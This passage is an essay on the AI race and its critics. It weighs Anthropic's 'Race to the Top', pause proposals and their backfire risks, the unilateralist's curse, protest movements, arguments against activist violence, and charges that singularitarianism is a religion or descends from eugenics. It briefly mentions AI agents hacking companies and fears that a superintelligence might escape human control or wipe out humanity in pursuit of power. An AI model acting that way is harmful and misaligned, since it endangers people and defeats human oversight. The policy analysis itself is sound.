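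Each group wanted an alternative to the leaders of the day, so more companies ended up competing to lead. This doesn't prove that any of them was wrong to start, because chips and data were getting cheaper anyway and other people might have built similar systems a few years later. But by acting on their belief that somebody would build AGI, the founders made that more likely.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic with a different version of the argument. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts talented people and customers, and its competitors copy it to keep up. He denies that the aim is to rush to safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies nearly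 always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this.

This influence could matter as much as finishing first. In the case above, suppose the newcomer's influence lowers the others' risk from 30% to 27%. The overall risk then falls to 23% before counting the faster race, so the newcomer still lowers the overall risk as long as the faster race adds less than seven points. Amodei admits a tension here, because a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

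Good evidence that the strategy helped would be a list of safety practices that rivals adopted after Anthropic did and probably would not have adopted otherwise. One candidate is Anthropic's agreement to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, since the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Stronger evidence would be a rival copying an expensive practice that the public and the government weren't already demanding. Amodei's stories about recruits fit his theory, but he is not a neutral witness, and nobody has compared the stories with what rivals did and when.

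Evidence of harm would include rivals releasing models early in response to Anthropic's, investors putting more money into the race because of its success, and the company weakening its own commitments under pressure. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is also evidence of harm, unless other companies would have made the same progress at the same time. An earlier episode suggests they might have. Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race started anyway. Anthropic's caution achieved little, which also makes it less likely that its later releases caused most of the acceleration.

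### How a pause could backfire

The case for a pause starts from the same facts. If several companies are only months apart and each is hurrying because of the others, slowing them all down at once gives researchers more time without rewarding the least careful company. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

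The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from competition with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead, so it probably needs an agreement with China whatever its companies do. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

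*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, though Bostrom doesn't oppose every pause. Several concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners predict disaster and none happens, people may ignore later warnings. Campaigners can reply that nobody will know the right moment until it has passed, and that waiting for a clear warning is reckless if the first one could be the disaster itself. That is a fair reply, but false alarms could still make people less likely to believe later warnings.

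A ban on large training runs might also lead developers to move to less cooperative countries or continue in secret, and an exemption for national security might hand AI over to the military. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban. If those improvements made training three times as efficient each year, then after a two-year pause a developer with the same budget could train a model using nine times the effective computing power of the last one, and the world would have had no practice with anything in between.

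Yudkowsky and Soares would address the last problem by also banning research into better algorithms and controlling the data centres. But this makes other items on Bostrom's list more likely. Inspectors who can find every large cluster of chips, and police who can stop people from publishing algorithms, could form part of a very oppressive government. A strict pause may also be hard to end, although a loose one is easy to evade. Campaigners who want a worldwide halt need to explain how they would limit the enforcers' power, for instance by allowing inspections of data centres but not of private computers. Such limits would be harder to maintain if dangerous models could run on ordinary computers, which is one of Bostrom's more extreme scenarios.

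Bostrom also worries that a short pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who wants to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Governments could give a pause an end date, but they might keep renewing it for the same reason.

The remaining items are mostly political. A call for a pause might produce useless paperwork, deepen a recession, make rivals more aware of AI's strategic importance, drive some supporters to extremism, or unite the industry against safety researchers. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and some of these could happen without a pause. Governments are already competing over AI, for example. He also says a failed campaign might do some good, for example by making funding for safety research look like a moderate compromise. His list gives good reasons to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't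 show that trying to slow AI down is usually a mistake.

Of the arrangements he compares, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Leads now last only a few months, so it can achieve only a limited amount. A government could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom thinks this more likely to militarise AI or to last too long. An international ban would reduce the risk of militarisation and increase the risk of the pause lasting too long. He seems more comfortable with a limited deal in which, say, the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

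### When any one group can act

Whether people build, release or break a pause, a single group can often make the decision for everyone. The unilateralist's curse therefore gets worse as more groups become able to act. With ten groups, each with a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a disastrous AI safe to release, there was a 65% chance that at least one would release it. With 20 independent groups, the chance is

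1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

To keep the overall risk down to 10%, each group would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time, so being a little more careful is not enough. Cutting each group's error rate from 10% to 5% would still leave a 64% chance of disaster.

The group that acts is usually the most overoptimistic one. Groups can guard against this by acting only if most of the others agree. If releasing the AI required approval from 11 of the 20 groups, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below one in a million.

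That figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but AI companies use similar methods, hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers. If they would all miss the same flaw, the chance that somebody releases the AI is only 10%, but a vote wouldn't prevent that release. The vote would then need to include people who think differently, such as outside evaluators and experts who have no stake in the release.

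Giving every group a veto would also be a mistake. If releasing an AI would be good and each of 20 groups had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would block it. Accelerationists can use this to argue against letting any regulator anywhere stop a useful product. The argument is much weaker when a mistaken release could kill everyone and a mistaken refusal only causes a delay, since the groups can reconsider later.

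The unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody may stop anyone else, since the most optimistic group then decides for everybody. A pause has the same problem, as a single country or company that underestimates the danger can break it. Campaigners for a pause therefore need some way to check on everyone, because it isn't enough for most developers to be sensible.

### Marches and voluntary limits

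In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon were among those who signed it. These conditions for ending the ban partly address Bostrom's worry about a permanent one. But the institute didn't specify how much consensus would be enough, and experts in a new field may disagree for decades.

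A year later, protesters were demanding a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules for AI. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a walkout on 20 October across 50 American cities and college campuses. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a group founded that summer by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions. Only about two dozen people protested at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Someone can support such a pause without believing in a singularity.

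The marchers in London on 21 November sounded much more like singularitarians. About a thousand people walked from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, though Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds. Chris, 33, told Anadolu that AI might pass human level within a year or two and go straight on to superintelligence. He feared it could wipe out humanity in pursuit of more power, and wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely. Alastair, 60, expected people to lose control of an intelligence explosion, and called for international cooperation to stop a race that nobody would win.

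Good and Yudkowsky would have recognised this forecast, though in 2000 Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from it. People draw different conclusions mainly because they disagree about what the first superintelligence will do and whether governments can stop it.

Pause AI UK has grown quickly since its first protest, in 2023, which only two people attended. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported in September that tens of thousands had signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030. The group's director, Joseph Miller, thought 10% "somewhat optimistic" without a pause, but he expected people to realise the danger and stop. The surge suggests that frightening incidents can persuade people faster than years of argument. It is weaker evidence of how many will stay involved, since far fewer people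 marched two months later than had signed up.

The companies were also talking about slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement of 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

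The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can do other work during the six weeks, such as looking for better algorithms, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress. The delay still has some value, because better security could stop somebody from stealing the model, and a company that has paused once may find it easier to do so again.

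Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using a new model to help develop more capable ones, which would directly slow the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that, if the company kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Such delays are useful but short compared with the many years that Lifland thinks alignment needs.

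On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards before passing each limit.

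This is a striking proposal from a company that set out to build AGI, and it goes further than asking for better alignment. But Altman and Brockman want all the leading companies to adopt the limits, so very little will change unless competitors agree. The companies would also need a way to measure how far an AI exceeds people, and they would have to apply it to unreleased models, because an internal model that is better than people at AI research could start an intelligence explosion even if the company never sold it.

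### Deceit, coercion and violence

An activist may wonder whether ordinary moral rules still apply if extinction is at stake. If even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth thousands of lives, a lie seems trivial and killing one person might seem justified. Most people would reject that conclusion, and even someone who cares only about consequences has good reasons to reject it.

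People who believe they face such an exceptional situation are usually mistaken. Suppose violence would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand cases in which an activist considers it, and that activists recognise 90% of those cases but also wrongly think violence is necessary in 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 cases, they would be right that violence was necessary in 90 and wrong in 4,995. Fewer than one in fifty of the people convinced that violence was necessary would be right, even though each of them would be right about 95% of the time overall. A firm rule against violence would therefore do much better than individual judgement.

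This is a numerical version of Yudkowsky's argument about human fallibility. The argument is stronger when people are frightened, angry or eager to be heroes, because they will find the case for violence more convincing than it deserves. The unilateralist's curse also strengthens it, because in a movement of tens of thousands, somebody will almost certainly misjudge a violent act as justified unless nearly everyone treats violence as forbidden.

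Violence would also be unlikely to work. Several companies in more than one country are building similar systems, so an attack on one would leave the others running. The victims would deserve and receive public sympathy, governments would watch peaceful campaigners more closely, and companies would share less about their safety problems. Bostrom lists extremism among the ways a campaign for a pause could backfire, because it could polarise people so much that sensible policy became impossible.

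Coercion by governments is a harder question, since every enforceable law involves some. In his 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce a worldwide ban. Critics accused him of advocating violence. He has distinguished this from violence by individuals, which is reasonable because governments can announce a treaty in advance, debate it in public, and let anyone avoid the penalties by obeying it. But an air strike on a country that has not signed the treaty could start a war, possibly a nuclear one. Supporters of a ban have to take that risk into account, as supporters of faster AI must with the risk of extinction.

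*The Plan to Singularity* is stricter about deceit than its attitude to regulation might suggest. "One mustn't lie to the reader," Yudkowsky wrote. Writers should not say anything they don't believe, or appeal to emotions they would not act on themselves. They could leave startling details out of an introduction, as long as readers who later learned the whole story would not feel lied to. For instance, a writer could tell newcomers that superhuman minds would help people, without mentioning that these minds might take the solar system apart and rebuild it.

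Many readers would probably feel deceived by that omission. Yudkowsky thought it acceptable to let them picture whatever they could imagine, but people can't agree to a future that the writer has deliberately left vague. His test is still useful if the readers get to apply it. An AI company could ask whether its customers would feel misled if they saw its private estimates of the risk, and a pause campaigner could ask the same about supporters who joined out of worry about data centres' water use. Dishonesty especially harms people who rely mainly on warnings, because the public can ignore their later ones.

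Campaign groups generally rule out violence. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, which advertises a march in London on 5 December 2026, calls the group "a non-violent grassroots movement". PauseAI asks its protesters to be peaceful and obey the law. Stop AI practises non-violent civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Blocking a door is a mild form of coercion, but if the protesters are wrong about AI, the harm is limited to delaying some people on their way to work. Protesters who act openly and accept arrest also leave the final decision to a court and the public.

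## The charge that it is a religion

Critics have compared belief in the singularity to religion for decades, and people who disagree about AI now use the comparison against each other. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the 20-year-old suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence, and that his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack, and Andreessen blamed it on the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

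People who call singularitarianism a religion may mean that its story resembles prophecies of the end of the world, that its followers believe out of fear of death, or that they behave like members of a sect. One of these claims could be true and the others false, and they have different consequences for someone deciding whether to join in.

### Prophecies of the end times

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, borrowing the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". In the Rapture, which many evangelical Christians expect, Jesus takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a world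 divided between good and evil, and expected a perfect new world in which people would have purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in authors such as Kurzweil, who hope to leave their mortal bodies by uploading their minds.

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped singularitarianism with six related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres told Religion News Service that the whole bundle is a "secular religion" that promises immortality, paradise and, for people who have their bodies frozen, resurrection. On this account, accelerationists and people who warn of extinction share a religion, although they disagree about nearly everything else.

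Early singularitarians made the comparison with religion easy. Yudkowsky called the best outcome "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, and looked forward to upgrading everyone to "godhood". He wrote that people who imagine a superintelligence start to reshape themselves in its image. He also described a benefit that many religious people would recognise. Because he was working to end every evil in the world, he felt none of the usual guilt about other people's suffering and could look any starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye.

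These similarities arise because people have always wanted to live longer and suffer less, and they look to both religion and technology for help. Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* describes transhumanism as a modern form of an ancient wish to transform human life, which people before the Enlightenment could express only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practice. The resemblance to religion is not evidence that the technology is impossible, since Daedalus flew in Greek myth more than two thousand years before anyone built an aeroplane.

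Still, people easily believe a familiar story, and they may use it to fill gaps in the evidence. Prophecies usually predict that either salvation or destruction will come soon, and they give an important role to the people who foresaw it. The parts of the singularity story that fit this pattern need the most checking. For example, METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is not evidence about whether AI will abolish death. It is also compatible with less extreme futures, in which AI cures some diseases, puts many people out of work and neither saves nor destroys humanity. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that presenting a choice between salvation and apocalypse makes AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it.

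Horgan also argued, as summarised in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, that copying a mind into a computer would be extremely difficult, because neuroscientists are very far from understanding how brain cells encode thoughts and each mind seems to be unique. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will upload their mind soon, but it doesn't apply to the AI that companies create through machine learning, which doesn't require decoding a brain. Calling the singularity religious doesn't strengthen the argument in either case.

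Some scholars and activists also object to putting so many people into one religion. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and leaves out much of the history of AI. The people it groups together also disagree too much about the future to share much of a prophecy. Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly, pointed out that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone or make them immortal.

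### The principle of Ultratechnology

Yudkowsky anticipated the comparison and tried to keep religion out of his definition of a Singularitarian. His principle of Ultratechnology requires the singularity to be a natural event with ordinary causes. He distinguished technology, which works when someone presses a button, from magic, which works when someone chants a spell. Singularitarians could believe that the singularity would set off Armageddon, as long as they treated Armageddon as a separate event. He said that anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist".

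He didn't mind religious motives if they had no effect on the engineering. He said he would even use a magic ritual to create an AI if he were convinced it would work, though history made him doubt that it would. He worried mainly that "loonies" would adopt the word once the movement went public.

The principle does mark an important difference from religion, because singularitarians have to say what will cause the singularity. Critics can then look for the weak step, as Thorstad did with diminishing returns, whereas no experiment can disprove a prophet's claim that the end will come because God has decided it. But a theory can rely on natural causes without being scientific, as phrenology did in the nineteenth century when it judged people's characters from the bumps on their skulls.

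Kurzweil has answered the charge by pointing to his data on the growth of computing power. This is the right kind of answer, because anyone can check the data and the growth could stop. But the data cover only part of what he predicts. They can't show that people will be able to upload their minds, or that they would enjoy it.

Many well-founded warnings also resemble prophecies. In the spring of 1991, a small group of experts told people living near Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines to leave their homes because a catastrophe was approaching. Tens of thousands left, and in June the volcano produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan gives the example of Covid-19, which rationalists took seriously while many people were still saying that masks didn't work.

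Critics can reply that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. This record is a good reason to be sceptical of anyone who announces a date, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to count a prediction that had come true.

### Fear of death

Horgan began his 2008 essay by describing his own ageing. He was 54, with grey hair, a bad knee and a poor memory, and he wrote that he "would love to believe" in the singularity. He evidently felt the same wish he suspected in others, but it did not convince him. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, so he might just live to see it.

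Kurzweil doesn't want to die, but that doesn't show that his forecast is wrong. Accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé was right that benzene has a ring structure, even though he said he thought of it while dreaming about a snake biting its own tail.

When Horgan asked Yudkowsky why he was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Whether a self-improving AI would race ahead or stall depends on how much better its algorithms can get. Some people would be escapists in either case, so finding an escapist is very weak evidence about the algorithms. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, where the reason for disbelief should be that someone has looked, not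 that only children believe in goblins.

He is right about the algorithms, but most people can't check the evidence for themselves. They have to rely on experts, so the experts' motives matter. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and then an expert predicts that it will. If the expert would make this prediction in 80% of the cases where it was true and 20% of those where it was false, your estimate should rise to 50%. Now suppose the expert is desperate to live forever, and would make the same prediction in 60% of the cases where it was false. Your estimate should then rise only to 25%.

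The expert's motive makes the prediction weaker evidence for superintelligence, but not evidence against it, so your estimate doesn't fall below 20%. A suspect motive is a reason to rely less on the expert's judgement and more on evidence that others can check. The motive matters most when the evidence is secret, as with the data Anthropic redacted from METR's report, or when a forecast depends on many small judgements that could all be biased in the same direction.

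The same rule applies to critics. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, turned to transhumanism to fill "a religion-shaped hole", and is now an "ardent apostate" from that too. Dismissing Torres's criticism as the bitterness of a former believer would also be committing the genetic fallacy. People can also have motives for not believing in the singularity, such as the relief of thinking that AI won't take their jobs or kill their children.

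Even if fear of death motivates activists, it doesn't explain which side they take, since it can be a reason to speed up AI or to stop it. Yudkowsky told Horgan that his own wish for a very long life was rather abstract. He wanted to live one more day, expected to want the same thing tomorrow, and inferred the longer wish from that. Fear of death is hardly a disreputable motive, since it also leads people to fund a lot of cancer research.

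In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the psychologists Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 members of the public to read a story about a scientist who lets tiny robots replace his brain cells one by one. His body dies, and he wakes up inside a computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, moral approval of his decision averaged 4.6 among people who believed that death is the end, 4.2 among those who were unsure and 3.9 among those who believed in an afterlife. This fits the idea that uploading appeals to people as a substitute for heaven, but the differences are small, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. They also cite an earlier finding that people who are more anxious about death approve more of uploading.

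A survey about freezing the dead for later revival found something different. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, analysed answers from 1,478 people who had responded to advertisements on Craigslist. People who wanted to see the future were somewhat more likely than others to be excited by the idea and plan to look into it, but people who said that death frightened them were not. The researchers belong to a foundation that promotes cryopreservation and might prefer its customers to appear curious rather than scared, so the result is worth repeating independently. Neither survey was about activists, and someone who approves of uploading may never do anything to bring it about.

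### Roko's basilisk

Critics who call the movement a sect often mention a 2010 post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky had founded the year before. In it, a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped create it. Fear of the punishment would give people a reason to help. Anyone who read the argument would then be in danger, because they could no longer claim that they hadn't known. People named the idea after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that could kill with a single glance, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

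Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk for five years. Singler (2016), in *Don't read this post*, quotes the notice, which said the original post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Later writers dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated, according to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*.

The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the basilisk with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that someone who believes in God and is wrong loses very little, while someone who doesn't believe and is wrong may go to hell. Singler's paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the episode as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in a setting people think of as secular. The forum's members had mocked religion and wanted to perfect human reason, yet they were discussing an all-powerful being that punished unbelievers.

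Pascal's wager and the basilisk share a weakness. Someone who follows Pascal might choose the wrong god and be punished by the right one. Similarly, a different superintelligence might punish people for helping its rival, or for giving in to threats. If nobody can say which of these punishments is more likely, the threats give no reason to do anything. The basilisk also fails to explain why the AI would punish anyone, since once it exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped. Anyone who takes the threat seriously has to accept an unusual theory of decision-making under which the AI would carry it out anyway.

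The episode is poor evidence of what moves anyone to work on AI. It shows that a few people on one forum took a strange argument very seriously. The ban does look like a religious authority suppressing a forbidden idea, but a sect that wanted recruits would have had every reason to spread this one, since anyone who believed it would fear being tortured for not helping.

### Groups that went wrong

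More serious evidence for the sect charge comes from Brennan, who interviewed ten people with ties to troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community. The worst were the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, some staff came to believe in demons, and factions fought each other with occult rituals.

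Scholars of abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as a leader's excuse for control, but most of the people Brennan spoke to thought the beliefs were the main cause. The Zizians had argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened. Some groups persuaded their members that the fate of humanity depended on everything they did, which made a quarrel about washing up feel enormously important.

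In 2000, Yudkowsky tried to prevent fanaticism. He wrote that his principles were not articles of faith, that he had no authority over other singularitarians, and that respect for intelligence would protect them from "the banality of fanaticism". He promised to keep laughing at himself and to let "That's stupid" override any ideology. These are good habits, but people who have fooled themselves can't rely on their own sense of what is stupid. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust experts sometimes can't reason well on their own and end up trusting someone less reliable instead.

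Checks from outside seem to work better. The healthier groups worked on things they could visibly fail at, like writing software, while the worst ones discussed each other's feelings for ten hours at a time and had hardly anyone else to talk to. Brennan advises readers to be wary of long, abstract chains of reasoning, especially if they conclude that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. The singularitarian case for activism is such a chain. That is a good reason not to stake everything on it and to stay in touch with friends who disagree, though it doesn't refute the case.

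The same beliefs can also do people good. Mike Blume was lonely, depressed and out of work when he joined an early rationalist house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He became a programmer and now gives money to AI safety and global health. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Brennan looked for groups that had gone wrong, and nobody has counted how often groups go wrong in comparable communities.

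Less dramatic habits also attract suspicion. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes people who leave stable careers and move across the country, and says it is easy in the San Francisco Bay Area to work and live with others in the field. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion" (quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*). Insularity doesn't make these people wrong, but agreement among a hundred friends who learned about AI risk from the same essays is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred strangers who worked it out separately.

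They may agree less than outsiders think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more dissent from the field's standard views than expected. Other supposed signs of religion are just decoration. In *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, Metz (2025) called a rationalist conference centre in Berkeley "a temple" and mentioned its stained-glass windows, but the centre is an old hotel.

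### What researchers know about activists' motives

Researchers have asked people in AI what they expect much more often than what motivates them. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked participants, many from leading AI companies, whether AI would automate AI research, in interviews lasting 40 to 60 minutes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how familiar experts were with AI safety ideas. Studies like these can show who believes in a singularity, but not why some believers become activists.

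Two surveys from 2024 came closer. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* used answers from about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. The alignment researchers broadly supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Berg reports that how much they valued liberty was the most useful trait in a model built to predict their answers. The model used only personality, values and moral attitudes, so it can't show whether these mattered more than the researchers' beliefs about the danger.

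The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time in San Francisco with people building AI, and she found that their motives vary. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) describes some as sincere optimists and others as convinced that AI is coming whatever they do. Some fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", and a few hope to create a worthy successor to humanity. Fear of poverty is an ordinary reason to take a well-paid job, and it fits the religious explanation badly. But Sun's account doesn't show how common each motive is.

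The marchers are just as varied. At a London protest in February 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they were there out of concern for safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. One marcher expected superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise welcomed progress in AI, and dismissed worries about its water use as dumb (*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026)). In San Francisco that July, the novelist Robin Sloan marched because he admired the march's precise demand that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed at home if the message had been only that AI is bad.

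These are a speech and two personal accounts, so they show that the motives differ but not what most marchers think. Sociologists can find out by surveying protesters. American University's *Environmental Equity, Conflict, & Justice* describes how a team of four surveyed people in a crowd of around 100,000 at a "No Kings" protest in Philadelphia, asking about their reasons for coming, their political beliefs and their earlier activism. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of AI marchers or accelerationists, so claims about what drives either group are largely untested.

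To find out why belief in a singularity leads some people to activism, researchers would have to survey both marchers and people who expect a singularity but do nothing about it. If the two groups were equally afraid of death, that fear could not explain why only one of them marches.

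## The charge that it serves the powerful

Activists can have good motives and still serve someone else's interests, for instance if their warnings help AI companies attract investors. Gebru and Torres make the broader accusation that singularitarianism and related ideologies started the race to build AGI and are now used to excuse the harm it causes.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres published their case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

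1. Singularitarianism and six related outlooks share many of the same people and ideas.
2. They descend from the eugenics movement and keep some of its attitudes.
3. They motivate the people who fund and run the race to build AGI.
4. The race harms people today, especially those with the least power, while companies claim that it will benefit everyone.

"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want people to merge with technology, settle space and re-engineer the universe. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good.

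In a public discussion with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they needed an acronym because listing every movement each person belonged to took too long. Torres gave the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, is close to the cosmist Ben Goertzel and helped to found longtermism. Bostrom's institute in Oxford also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

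Bostrom's career is good evidence that the leaders of these movements know one another but poor evidence about the members, since an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets may never have heard of cosmism.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that people who disagree about AI often share assumptions that outsiders would find strange. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, for instance, both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections.

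This is a fair comparison, but someone who wants to know whether taxes will rise needs to know which party won. Similarly, you can't tell from the label "TESCREAList" whether a billionaire will pay for a data centre or for a campaign against it. Torres told Religion News Service that the two sides are having a family dispute and "share most everything else", and Brennan has regularly been to parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct. The two sides disagree about whether building superintelligence soon would kill everyone.

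### The link with eugenics

Early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having them. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises how Gebru and Torres connect these eugenicists with AGI. A second wave of eugenicists hoped to use genetic engineering to improve people within one generation, and transhumanists want to go further and create a superior posthuman species. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

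Gebru and Torres also find old prejudices among people active today. They quote offensive remarks by leading figures, and they point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist who has argued that genes may partly explain differences in average IQ between racial groups.

Transhumanists usually reply that they want people to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws that did not require their consent. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice. The worry is reasonable, because parents might feel they had to buy a more intelligent child if all their neighbours had.

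Rejecting transhumanism because of its origins would be the genetic fallacy again. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented the statistical measure of correlation, which researchers routinely use when they look for racial bias in AI systems. Eugenics was wrong because it treated some people as worth less than others and forced them to obey. A critic of AGI therefore needs evidence that the people building it do the same. The quotations are evidence about the people quoted, but not about how many others agree with them or whether those attitudes affected any decision about AI. Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism, which required a singularity for everyone, is some evidence against the charge.

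### Whether ideas drive the race

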